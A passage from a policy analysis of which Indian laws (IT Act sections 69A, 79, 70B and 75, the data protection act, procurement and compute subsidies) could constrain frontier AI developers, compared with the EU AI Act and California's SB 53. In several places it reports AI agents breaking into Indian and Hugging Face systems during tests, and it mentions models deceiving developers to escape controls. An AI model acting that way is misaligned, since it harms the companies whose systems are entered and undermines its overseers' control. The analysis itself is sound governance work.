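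Krishnan said in July that India had also exchanged notes on possible AI rules with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led initiative. Those talks could give MeitY ideas for its own law even if neither the UN nor the leading AI countries agree on anything.

### Why the paper was late

Vaishnaw's original deadline passed in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper still had not appeared.

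The newspaper noted that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic had published an attack on some problems in lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. One of the company's internal models had found the attack. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the same batch of results included three papers supporting the security of some lattice systems. The timing does not show that these results delayed the Indian paper, which was already three weeks late when Anthropic published them.

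MeitY's reference to advanced models could mean that officials are expanding the paper to cover them. That would make the delay good for frontier safety, because the paper Vaishnaw outlined in October was mainly about the use of AI. The reference could also mean that officials are struggling to write rules for a technology that keeps changing. Krishnan warned in July that the law must keep pace with technology and that designing it would "take some time". Waiting for the technology to stabilise would be a poor plan, because frontier models are still improving quickly.

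The delay may also have a more ordinary cause. Government papers on AI often run late, and a second working paper on AI and copyright, due in February, had not appeared by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Even so, MeitY's choice of explanation shows that the ministry now treats progress in frontier AI as relevant to an Indian law, which was hard to tell from Vaishnaw's list of risks two months earlier.

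### Whether the law would cover frontier developers

The best evidence suggests that a law would cover frontier developers when they offer services in India. Aryan reported in April that the government's AI group would probably push for a framework that included developers of large language models. In July, *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* (ओझा, 2026), a Hindi report in Business Standard, went further, reporting that the government might use the law to set a broad risk framework for companies launching new AI services in India, and was reviewing safe harbour and AI companies' liability. Both reports describe plans that could have changed before October. Still, leaving ChatGPT out of such a law would be odd, given how many Indians use it.

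A duty that starts when a company launches a service in India would miss some of the most worrying cases. OpenAI never launched the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer that posts an open-weight model on a foreign website may not be offering a service in India, even if thousands of Indians download it. To cover these cases, the law would have to apply to training and testing, or to harm in India wherever the model was running. Ministers have not made clear whether it will.

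Existing law does not make clear how to classify a chatbot. During Parliament's monsoon session, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots and other generative AI services count as intermediaries, and so can receive safe harbour. IAPP reported that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that the answer depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. That may be correct, but it leaves companies unsure which duties they have. A new law could avoid the problem by regulating AI developers directly, whether or not they are also intermediaries.

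MeitY has shown some willingness to step in before a product launches. It sent notices to WhatsApp about a planned username feature over concerns about impersonation and scams. According to IAPP, this raised questions about whether the ministry was in effect using safe harbour to approve products in advance. The dispute was about fraud, though, and judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes quite different expertise.

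Vaishnaw announced no draft obligations in October, so his speeches give no firm basis for predicting that the law will require pre-release evaluation, set capability thresholds or make developers report accidents. They are also weak evidence that the law will omit these measures, since a minister has little reason to list technical requirements in a short speech. The consultation paper will be better evidence, particularly if it defines "developer" and specifies when a developer's duties begin.

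Even a strong proposal could take years to have any effect. The government would still have to consult, draft a bill and get it through Parliament, and then might need to write detailed rules. Parliament passed India's data protection law in 2023, but its requirements on children's data were still not fully in force in August 2026. At that pace, several generations of frontier models would become available in India before the AI law took effect.

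## What powers India has over frontier developers

An AI law could take years to have any effect, so for now India has to use its existing powers and bargaining positions to change what frontier developers do. The government can cut off a foreign AI service, and CERT-In can demand information about a cyber incident from almost anyone. But no existing power clearly lets an Indian official examine a frontier model before its release or stop a laboratory abroad from training one.

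### Blocking orders under section 69A

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government, or an officer it specially authorises, order an intermediary or a government agency to block public access to "any information" on any computer. According to the text in the Income Tax Department's *Section 69A*, the order must serve India's sovereignty, defence or security, its friendly relations with other countries, or public order, or prevent people from inciting serious crimes connected with these. Officials must record their reasons in writing. An intermediary that disobeys can be fined, and those responsible can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

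India has used Section 69A against whole apps for years. *Why Does India Keep Banning Apps?* (Kanchwala, 2026) traces the practice from TikTok in 2020 to Telegram in 2026. The government temporarily blocked Telegram over fears of cheating in a medical entrance exam, and the Delhi High Court upheld the block on 19 June. The court held that "information" includes an entire application or platform, according to *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A* (Jha, 2026). Justice Tejas Karia reasoned that Parliament had chosen a broad, technologically neutral definition, and that limiting it to individual posts or accounts could make the section useless. This reasoning applies equally to chatbots.

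Some lawyers were uneasy about how far the ruling goes. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, accepted that the statute's text supports blocking a whole platform but found no limiting principle in the judgment. Saruparia (2026), in *When 'Information' Swallowed Platform*, pointed out that the court's reasoning, which treats an application's codebase and databases as information, will outlast the exam emergency. A file of model parameters probably counts as information too, in which case the government could order Indian internet providers to block a page offering an open-weight model for download.

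India's blocking power works on foreign services because internet providers in India carry out the order, whether or not the developer cooperates. However, officials can use it only on limited grounds, such as the security of the state. A model that helps attackers break into power stations would threaten that security, but too little testing would not obviously do so on its own. Lack of testing is what triggered the permission requirement that MeitY withdrew in March 2024. A blocking order also gives officials no information about the model and leaves it unchanged for everyone outside India, including people who might use it against Indian targets.

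### Section 79 and the 2026 content rules

The immunity that intermediaries have for what their users post gives India less leverage over AI developers. Lawgist's *Exemption from liability of intermediary in certain cases* says the immunity covers third-party information, and that a service that does more than provide access must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. A video platform can often meet these conditions, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer would have trouble describing them as third-party information.

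Losing the immunity exposes a company to whatever liability a court finds under other laws, but carries no penalty of its own. A developer that never had the immunity would be unaffected. One that did have it would face new liability for releasing a dangerous model only if another law made the release unlawful.

Nevertheless, MeitY has used this section to create binding duties on AI without a new statute. It published draft rules on AI-generated content for consultation in October 2025, according to the industry's data security council, DSCI (2026). It issued the final rules on 10 February 2026 under section 87 of the Act, the general power to make rules, according to Chambers (2026). They took effect ten days later.

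Bar and Bench (2026) reported that the rules now define "information" used for unlawful acts to include synthetic material, so platforms' existing duties for unlawful posts also cover deepfakes. Besides labelling and the three-hour deadline for removal, MeitY added duties to attach provenance data, which records where synthetic material came from, and to handle complaints faster, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Companies that provide tools for generating such material must label the output if they are intermediaries. An intermediary that fails to comply risks losing its immunity (Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026)).

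MeitY went from a public draft to enforceable rules in about four months, and the speed led to minor drafting errors. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected, among other things, a reference to India's code of criminal procedure that should have been to the penal code.

The ministry could use the same method to impose some safety duties. It could require a platform that offers an image generator to test whether the tool produces sexual images of children, because that is part of taking care over unlawful content. Requiring a laboratory to report a training run would be much harder, because the laboratory is not carrying anyone else's information. Rules must stay within the Act that authorises them. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment to these rules that had created a government fact-checking unit, partly because the amendment went beyond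 the Act.

### CERT-In's power to demand information

CERT-In has the existing power best suited to frontier developers. Section 70B lets it demand information from and give directions to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies "and any other person" (Lawgist, *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency*). It can use this power only for its own functions, such as analysing cyber incidents, responding to emergencies and forecasting future incidents.

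Anyone who ignores CERT-In risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (₹10 million, roughly $100,000), or both. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Jan Vishwas Act Amends Provisions Of The IT Act* (2024) records that Parliament raised the maximum fine from ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) in 2023. Nyaykosh's *The Information Technology Act, 2000*, a government digest, still lists the old figure. Even the higher fine is trivial for a frontier developer. The possible prison term would matter more to a company with staff in India, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Only an officer authorised by CERT-In can start a prosecution.

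CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) give organisations six hours to report any of twenty types of incident, including unauthorised access to IT systems and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. CERT-In can also order a company to take protective action or supply information, in close to real time if necessary.

These directions may already apply to a laboratory whose agent breaks into an Indian company's server. An organisation must report an incident within six hours of "noticing" it, and the wording does not limit this duty to the victim. TaxGuru's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* reproduces CERT-In's answers to common questions, which are less clear on this point. Under one answer, any entity that notices an incident must report it and cannot transfer the duty by contract,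 but another assigns the duty to organisations "affected by" incidents, which suggests that only victims must report.

The difference matters for the cases CERT-In disclosed in October 2026, in which model providers found that their systems had entered Indian networks without the victims noticing. On the wide reading, each provider was legally required to report the intrusion within six hours of its internal review finding it, even though the disclosures looked voluntary. CERT-In could remove the doubt without a new statute by amending its directions to name AI developers.

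In the same answers, CERT-In applies the directions to foreign firms and asks companies that serve Indian users to name a contact person, even if they have no office in the country. But it states that the answers are not a legal document, and it promises to be reasonable in using its power to punish, when a company has deliberately failed to comply.

CERT-In's authority covers only cyber security. It could plausibly ask for the results of a model's hacking tests, arguing that it needs them to forecast attacks. However, when it asked laboratories in October to isolate their test systems, it used an advisory, not a direction. It could not use section 70B to ask whether the same model helps people make pathogens. The directions also do not require a developer to report a software flaw that its model has found, unless the flaw is connected with an incident. A company with a model like Claude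 Mythos could therefore know of many weaknesses in software that Indian banks use and have no duty under the directions to tell anyone in India.

### How far the Act reaches outside India

Section 75 of the Information Technology Act extends the law to offences and contraventions committed abroad, by people of any nationality, if the conduct involves a computer or network in India (Indian Kanoon's *Section 75 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*). It creates no duties or penalties of its own, so a prosecutor or claimant would have to show that the person had violated another section.

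An agent that enters an Indian server easily satisfies the geographical test. Section 43 of the Act lets a computer's owner claim compensation from a person who enters it without permission. Section 66 makes the same conduct a crime if the person acts dishonestly or fraudulently, which would be hard to prove against a company that lost track of its agent. A court also might not treat the agent's entry as the company's act, since Parliament wrote these provisions with human intruders in mind.

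Section 75 does not cover training a dangerous model in California, because that involves no computer in India. Even where the section applies, India needs a way to enforce its orders. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, laws that apply abroad mean little without arrangements for recognising orders across borders and for cooperation between governments. Without that cooperation, India's best hope is that the developer has staff, assets or customers in India that it wants to keep.

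### The data protection act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to foreign companies more directly than the IT Act does. It covers processing abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India, according to Baker McKenzie's *Territorial Scope*. It therefore applies to a company that stores Indian users' conversations in California.

The Data Protection Board can fine a company up to ₹250 crore for failing to secure personal data, 250 times CERT-In's maximum. The government can also order internet providers to block a company's service after a written reference from the Board, as Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) explains. The Board can make this reference only after penalising the company at least twice. Before ordering the block, the government must hear the company and conclude that blocking is necessary in the public interest.

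Most of these duties do not take effect until May 2027, under the timetable MeitY issued in November 2025. Digital India was still advertising a workshop to prepare organisations for the Act on 30 October 2026.

Once in force, the Act will give India substantial power over what AI companies do with personal data, but very little over how dangerous their models are. A developer could obtain every necessary consent and protect its users' records, and still release a model that helps terrorists design a nerve agent. The Act also exempts personal data that people have made public themselves, so it will give India little control over training on public web pages.

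### Licences, government contracts and processors

The remaining levers depend on somebody wanting something from the Indian state, such as a banking licence, a contract or cheap computing power.

MeitY lists the Reserve Bank, the securities regulator and the insurance regulator among the bodies that already enforce rules on technology and cyber security. Their response to Mythos took weeks. They could go further and allow licensed firms to buy frontier AI only under contracts that require independent tests, prompt notice of incidents and enough warning before a supplier cuts off access. A firm that ignored such a rule could be fined or, in an extreme case, lose its licence. A developer that refused the terms would lose the sale, but the regulator would not penalise it.

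The government can set similar terms when it buys AI for its own use. A ministry needs no new law to exclude suppliers that have not published recent tests for dangerous abilities, and it could cancel the contract of a supplier that broke its promise. This works only if the government can do without the product. In 2026 CERT-In waited seven months for access to Mythos, and a buyer in that position is unlikely to win many concessions.

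Subsidised computing power is India's only means of influencing frontier developers during training. The IndiaAI Mission aims to expand its shared pool to 100,000 processors. MeitY could require laboratories that use them to declare large training runs, test for dangerous abilities at set points and protect the finished model against theft. A laboratory that refused would lose its subsidised processors. The government could also attach conditions to the use of AIKosh, its public library of datasets and models, which held 273 sector-specific models in February 2026.

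These conditions would bind only Indian laboratories and would matter mainly if one of them came close to the frontier. They would not affect a foreign developer that trains on its own processors.

Foreign companies want sites in India for data centres, which need land, electricity and official approvals. The government could attach safety conditions to those approvals, such as requiring notice before anyone uses the site to train a very large model. So far it has been more interested in attracting the business, and its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 for serving customers from data centres in India. An Indian company may also own the building, as in OpenAI's agreement with Tata Consultancy Services, and would be left with unused space if negotiations failed.

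### Three models and nine levers

The table applies these powers to three cases.

| Lever | Model used only inside a US laboratory | Closed model sold online to an Indian bank | Chinese open-weight model on Indian servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 69A: blocking | No public service to block | Possible on security grounds, though a bank's private connection may not count as public access | Can block download pages and public services, but not erase private copies |
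| Section 79: immunity | No effect | Little effect, because the model writes the output | Some pressure on an Indian hosting company, none on the developer |
| Section 70B: CERT-In | Applies if the model causes a cyber incident in India | Covers the bank and the developer | Covers the Indian operator; very hard to enforce in China |
| Section 75: reach abroad | Only if an Indian computer is involved | Available if the developer breaks the Act, because the bank's computers are in India | Doubtful for publishing a model in China |
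| Data protection act | Possibly, if the laboratory trained it on Indian customers' data | Mainly binds the bank | Mainly binds the Indian operator |
| Sector regulators | No effect | Can set contract terms or forbid the bank to use it | Can restrict its use by licensed firms |
| Public procurement | Only through conditions on the company's other products | Applies if a public-sector bank is buying | Can exclude it from government systems |
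| Subsidised processors | No effect | No effect | Conditions possible if the operator uses them |
| Market and data-centre sites | Only as pressure on the company's other business | Real pressure if the developer wants more Indian customers | Almost none, since the developer may earn nothing from a download |

If an American laboratory trains a model that is exceptionally good at hacking and keeps it for internal research, no Indian agency has a right to know that the model exists. If the model escapes during a test and reads a Pune company's files, CERT-In can demand an explanation, and the company may be able to claim compensation. Both are available only after the intrusion. They could make the next test safer if the laboratory takes these consequences seriously, but India would have had no say in whether the first test was safe enough to run.

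India has much more control when a bank in Mumbai pays for a closed model over the internet. The Reserve Bank can tell the bank to restrict what the model does, insist on an audit or stop using it. CERT-In can ask both the bank and the developer for information if something goes wrong. The developer may agree to stronger safeguards for all its Indian customers to avoid losing them. But nobody can make the developer retrain the model, and a criminal in another country may have an account with fewer restrictions.

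When a Chinese open-weight model runs on a server in Hyderabad, India has more power over the operator than over the developer. Indian law applies to the server, its owner and whoever runs the model. CERT-In can order the operator to take action after an incident, and the operator can study the model's parameters and retrain its own copy. The developer in Hangzhou may not know that the copy exists. India cannot make the developer test the next version before release, and blocking the download page would achieve little once thousands of people had the file.

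In January 2025 Vaishnaw said that India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers, in response to worries about privacy. Hosting a model in India keeps users' data in the country, but it does not remove any dangerous abilities the model has, such as being able to explain how to make a pathogen.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, put duties directly on developers of the most capable models. The comparison below covers only those duties and the closest provisions in Indian law.

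| Subject | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | India's existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed if training used more than 10²⁵ operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No category for frontier models |
| Testing and safeguards | Developers must test models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish assessments of new models | No general duty |
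| Incidents | Serious incidents, reported without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Cyber incidents, reported within six hours |
| Models used only internally | Largely outside the Act until the developer puts the model on the EU market | Large developers must send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Covered mainly through cyber incidents that involve India |
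| Power over release | The European Commission can examine a model and restrict or withdraw it from the market | No power to approve or delay a release | Can block access on security grounds |
| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | ₹1 crore for defying CERT-In |

India could regulate foreign companies the way the EU does. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts models on the EU market, and those based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. An Indian law with the same rule would give officials someone to question and, if necessary, fine. CERT-In already asks foreign firms for a contact person, but only for cybersecurity.

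A fine tied to worldwide turnover would also give a large developer more reason to comply. Three percent of its turnover can be billions of dollars, too much to treat as an ordinary cost of business. India would still have to collect the money, which would be easiest from companies that do substantial business there.

California's law goes further on models that only their developers can use. The state can demand summaries of the risks from these models because many frontier developers are based there. India could try something similar by requiring any company that sells AI services in the country to report serious incidents involving any of its models, released or not. That rule would cover the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, because its developer sells ChatGPT in India. A laboratory with no Indian customers could still ignore the law.

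India should not copy the definition of an incident in California's SB 53. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside testing and materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that secretly reads an Indian company's business records during a test would probably fall outside all of these categories. CERT-In's list of incidents already includes unauthorised access, whether or not anyone is harmed.

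Open-weight models are hard to regulate under any of these laws. The EU exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Even then, a European fine is little threat to a Chinese developer with no European business. An Indian statute could put duties on anyone who hosts an open-weight model for the public in India, such as checking an independent evaluation before making it available, but those duties would not cover a criminal running a private copy.

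### Whether a large market gives India leverage

India is one of ChatGPT's two largest markets, so the government could in principle tell OpenAI to meet its safety terms or leave. The threat would be somewhat credible, because India has kept TikTok out since 2020 and was willing to block Telegram over an exam, even though both apps were popular.

A block would hurt India first. Students would lose a tutor, programmers would lose a tool they use every day, and start-ups that had built products on OpenAI's models would have to rebuild them. OpenAI's losses are harder to estimate because it has not disclosed how many of its Indian users pay. If most do not, it would lose much of the growth it hopes for but perhaps not much current income.

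India has the most leverage over a single developer that refuses terms its rivals have accepted, because that developer's users can switch to a competitor. If all the developers refuse, India has to give up the best models or back down.

India's demand also has to be fairly modest, such as copies of incident reports. A company is much less likely to let Indian officials decide when it may train its next model, especially if other governments would then ask for the same power.

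Blocking makes more sense as a bargaining threat than as protection against catastrophe, since it would stop some people in India from misusing a model but not attackers abroad.

### The agreements with the United States

India's bargaining position also depends on its relations with Washington. In early February 2026, the two governments announced a framework for a trade deal, in which they committed to tackling burdensome practices and other barriers to digital trade. They also planned to expand trade in technology, including graphics processors. On 20 February, during the AI summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. Alongside this, the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI, in which they favoured regulation that encourages innovation.

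These commitments are political, and none of them forbids India to regulate frontier models, but they would make a strict law diplomatically riskier. American officials could call a power to delay releases a barrier to digital trade, and India needs their goodwill to get advanced processors and models such as Mythos. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models showed how much Washington can harm India without intending to pressure it.

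India could reduce the risk of a dispute by applying the same duties to American, Chinese and Indian developers and keeping those duties close to what California already requires. The US government would find it awkward to call a reporting duty discriminatory when California imposes a similar one on American companies. Pax Silica, a group concerned with secure supply chains, would also be a reasonable place to propose that members warn one another when a model escapes from a test.

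### Relying on other countries' rules

India might avoid much of this trouble by leaving the regulation of frontier developers to the EU and California. If European officials make a company fix a dangerous model, people in India usually get the fixed version too, and Indian taxpayers pay nothing. Indian officials can also read the safety plans that California requires companies to publish. Because India has few specialists who can test frontier models, this is a sensible way to get part of the benefit of regulation.

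India would not receive the confidential information. Developers send their incident reports to European and Californian officials, who have no general duty to pass them on to CERT-In. Those officials also have little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Bhojpuri. A developer that finds European rules inconvenient can also launch elsewhere first. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024 for this reason. If another company did the same with a more dangerous model, Indians could be using it before EU officials had examined it.

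Foreign rules can also change without India having any say. The US Congress could override California's law, and the EU could weaken its own. If India had relied on those laws instead of passing a statute, it would then have no legal protection of its own.

A short Indian statute could combine the two approaches. It could accept the evaluations and incident reports that developers already prepare for the EU or California, as long as they send copies to CERT-In and the IndiaAI Safety Institute and add any incidents that affect India. This would add little work for developers, and India would not need to invent its own tests first. Officials would still have to depend on Indian hosts and their own testers for models whose makers report to neither the EU nor California, including many open-weight models from China.
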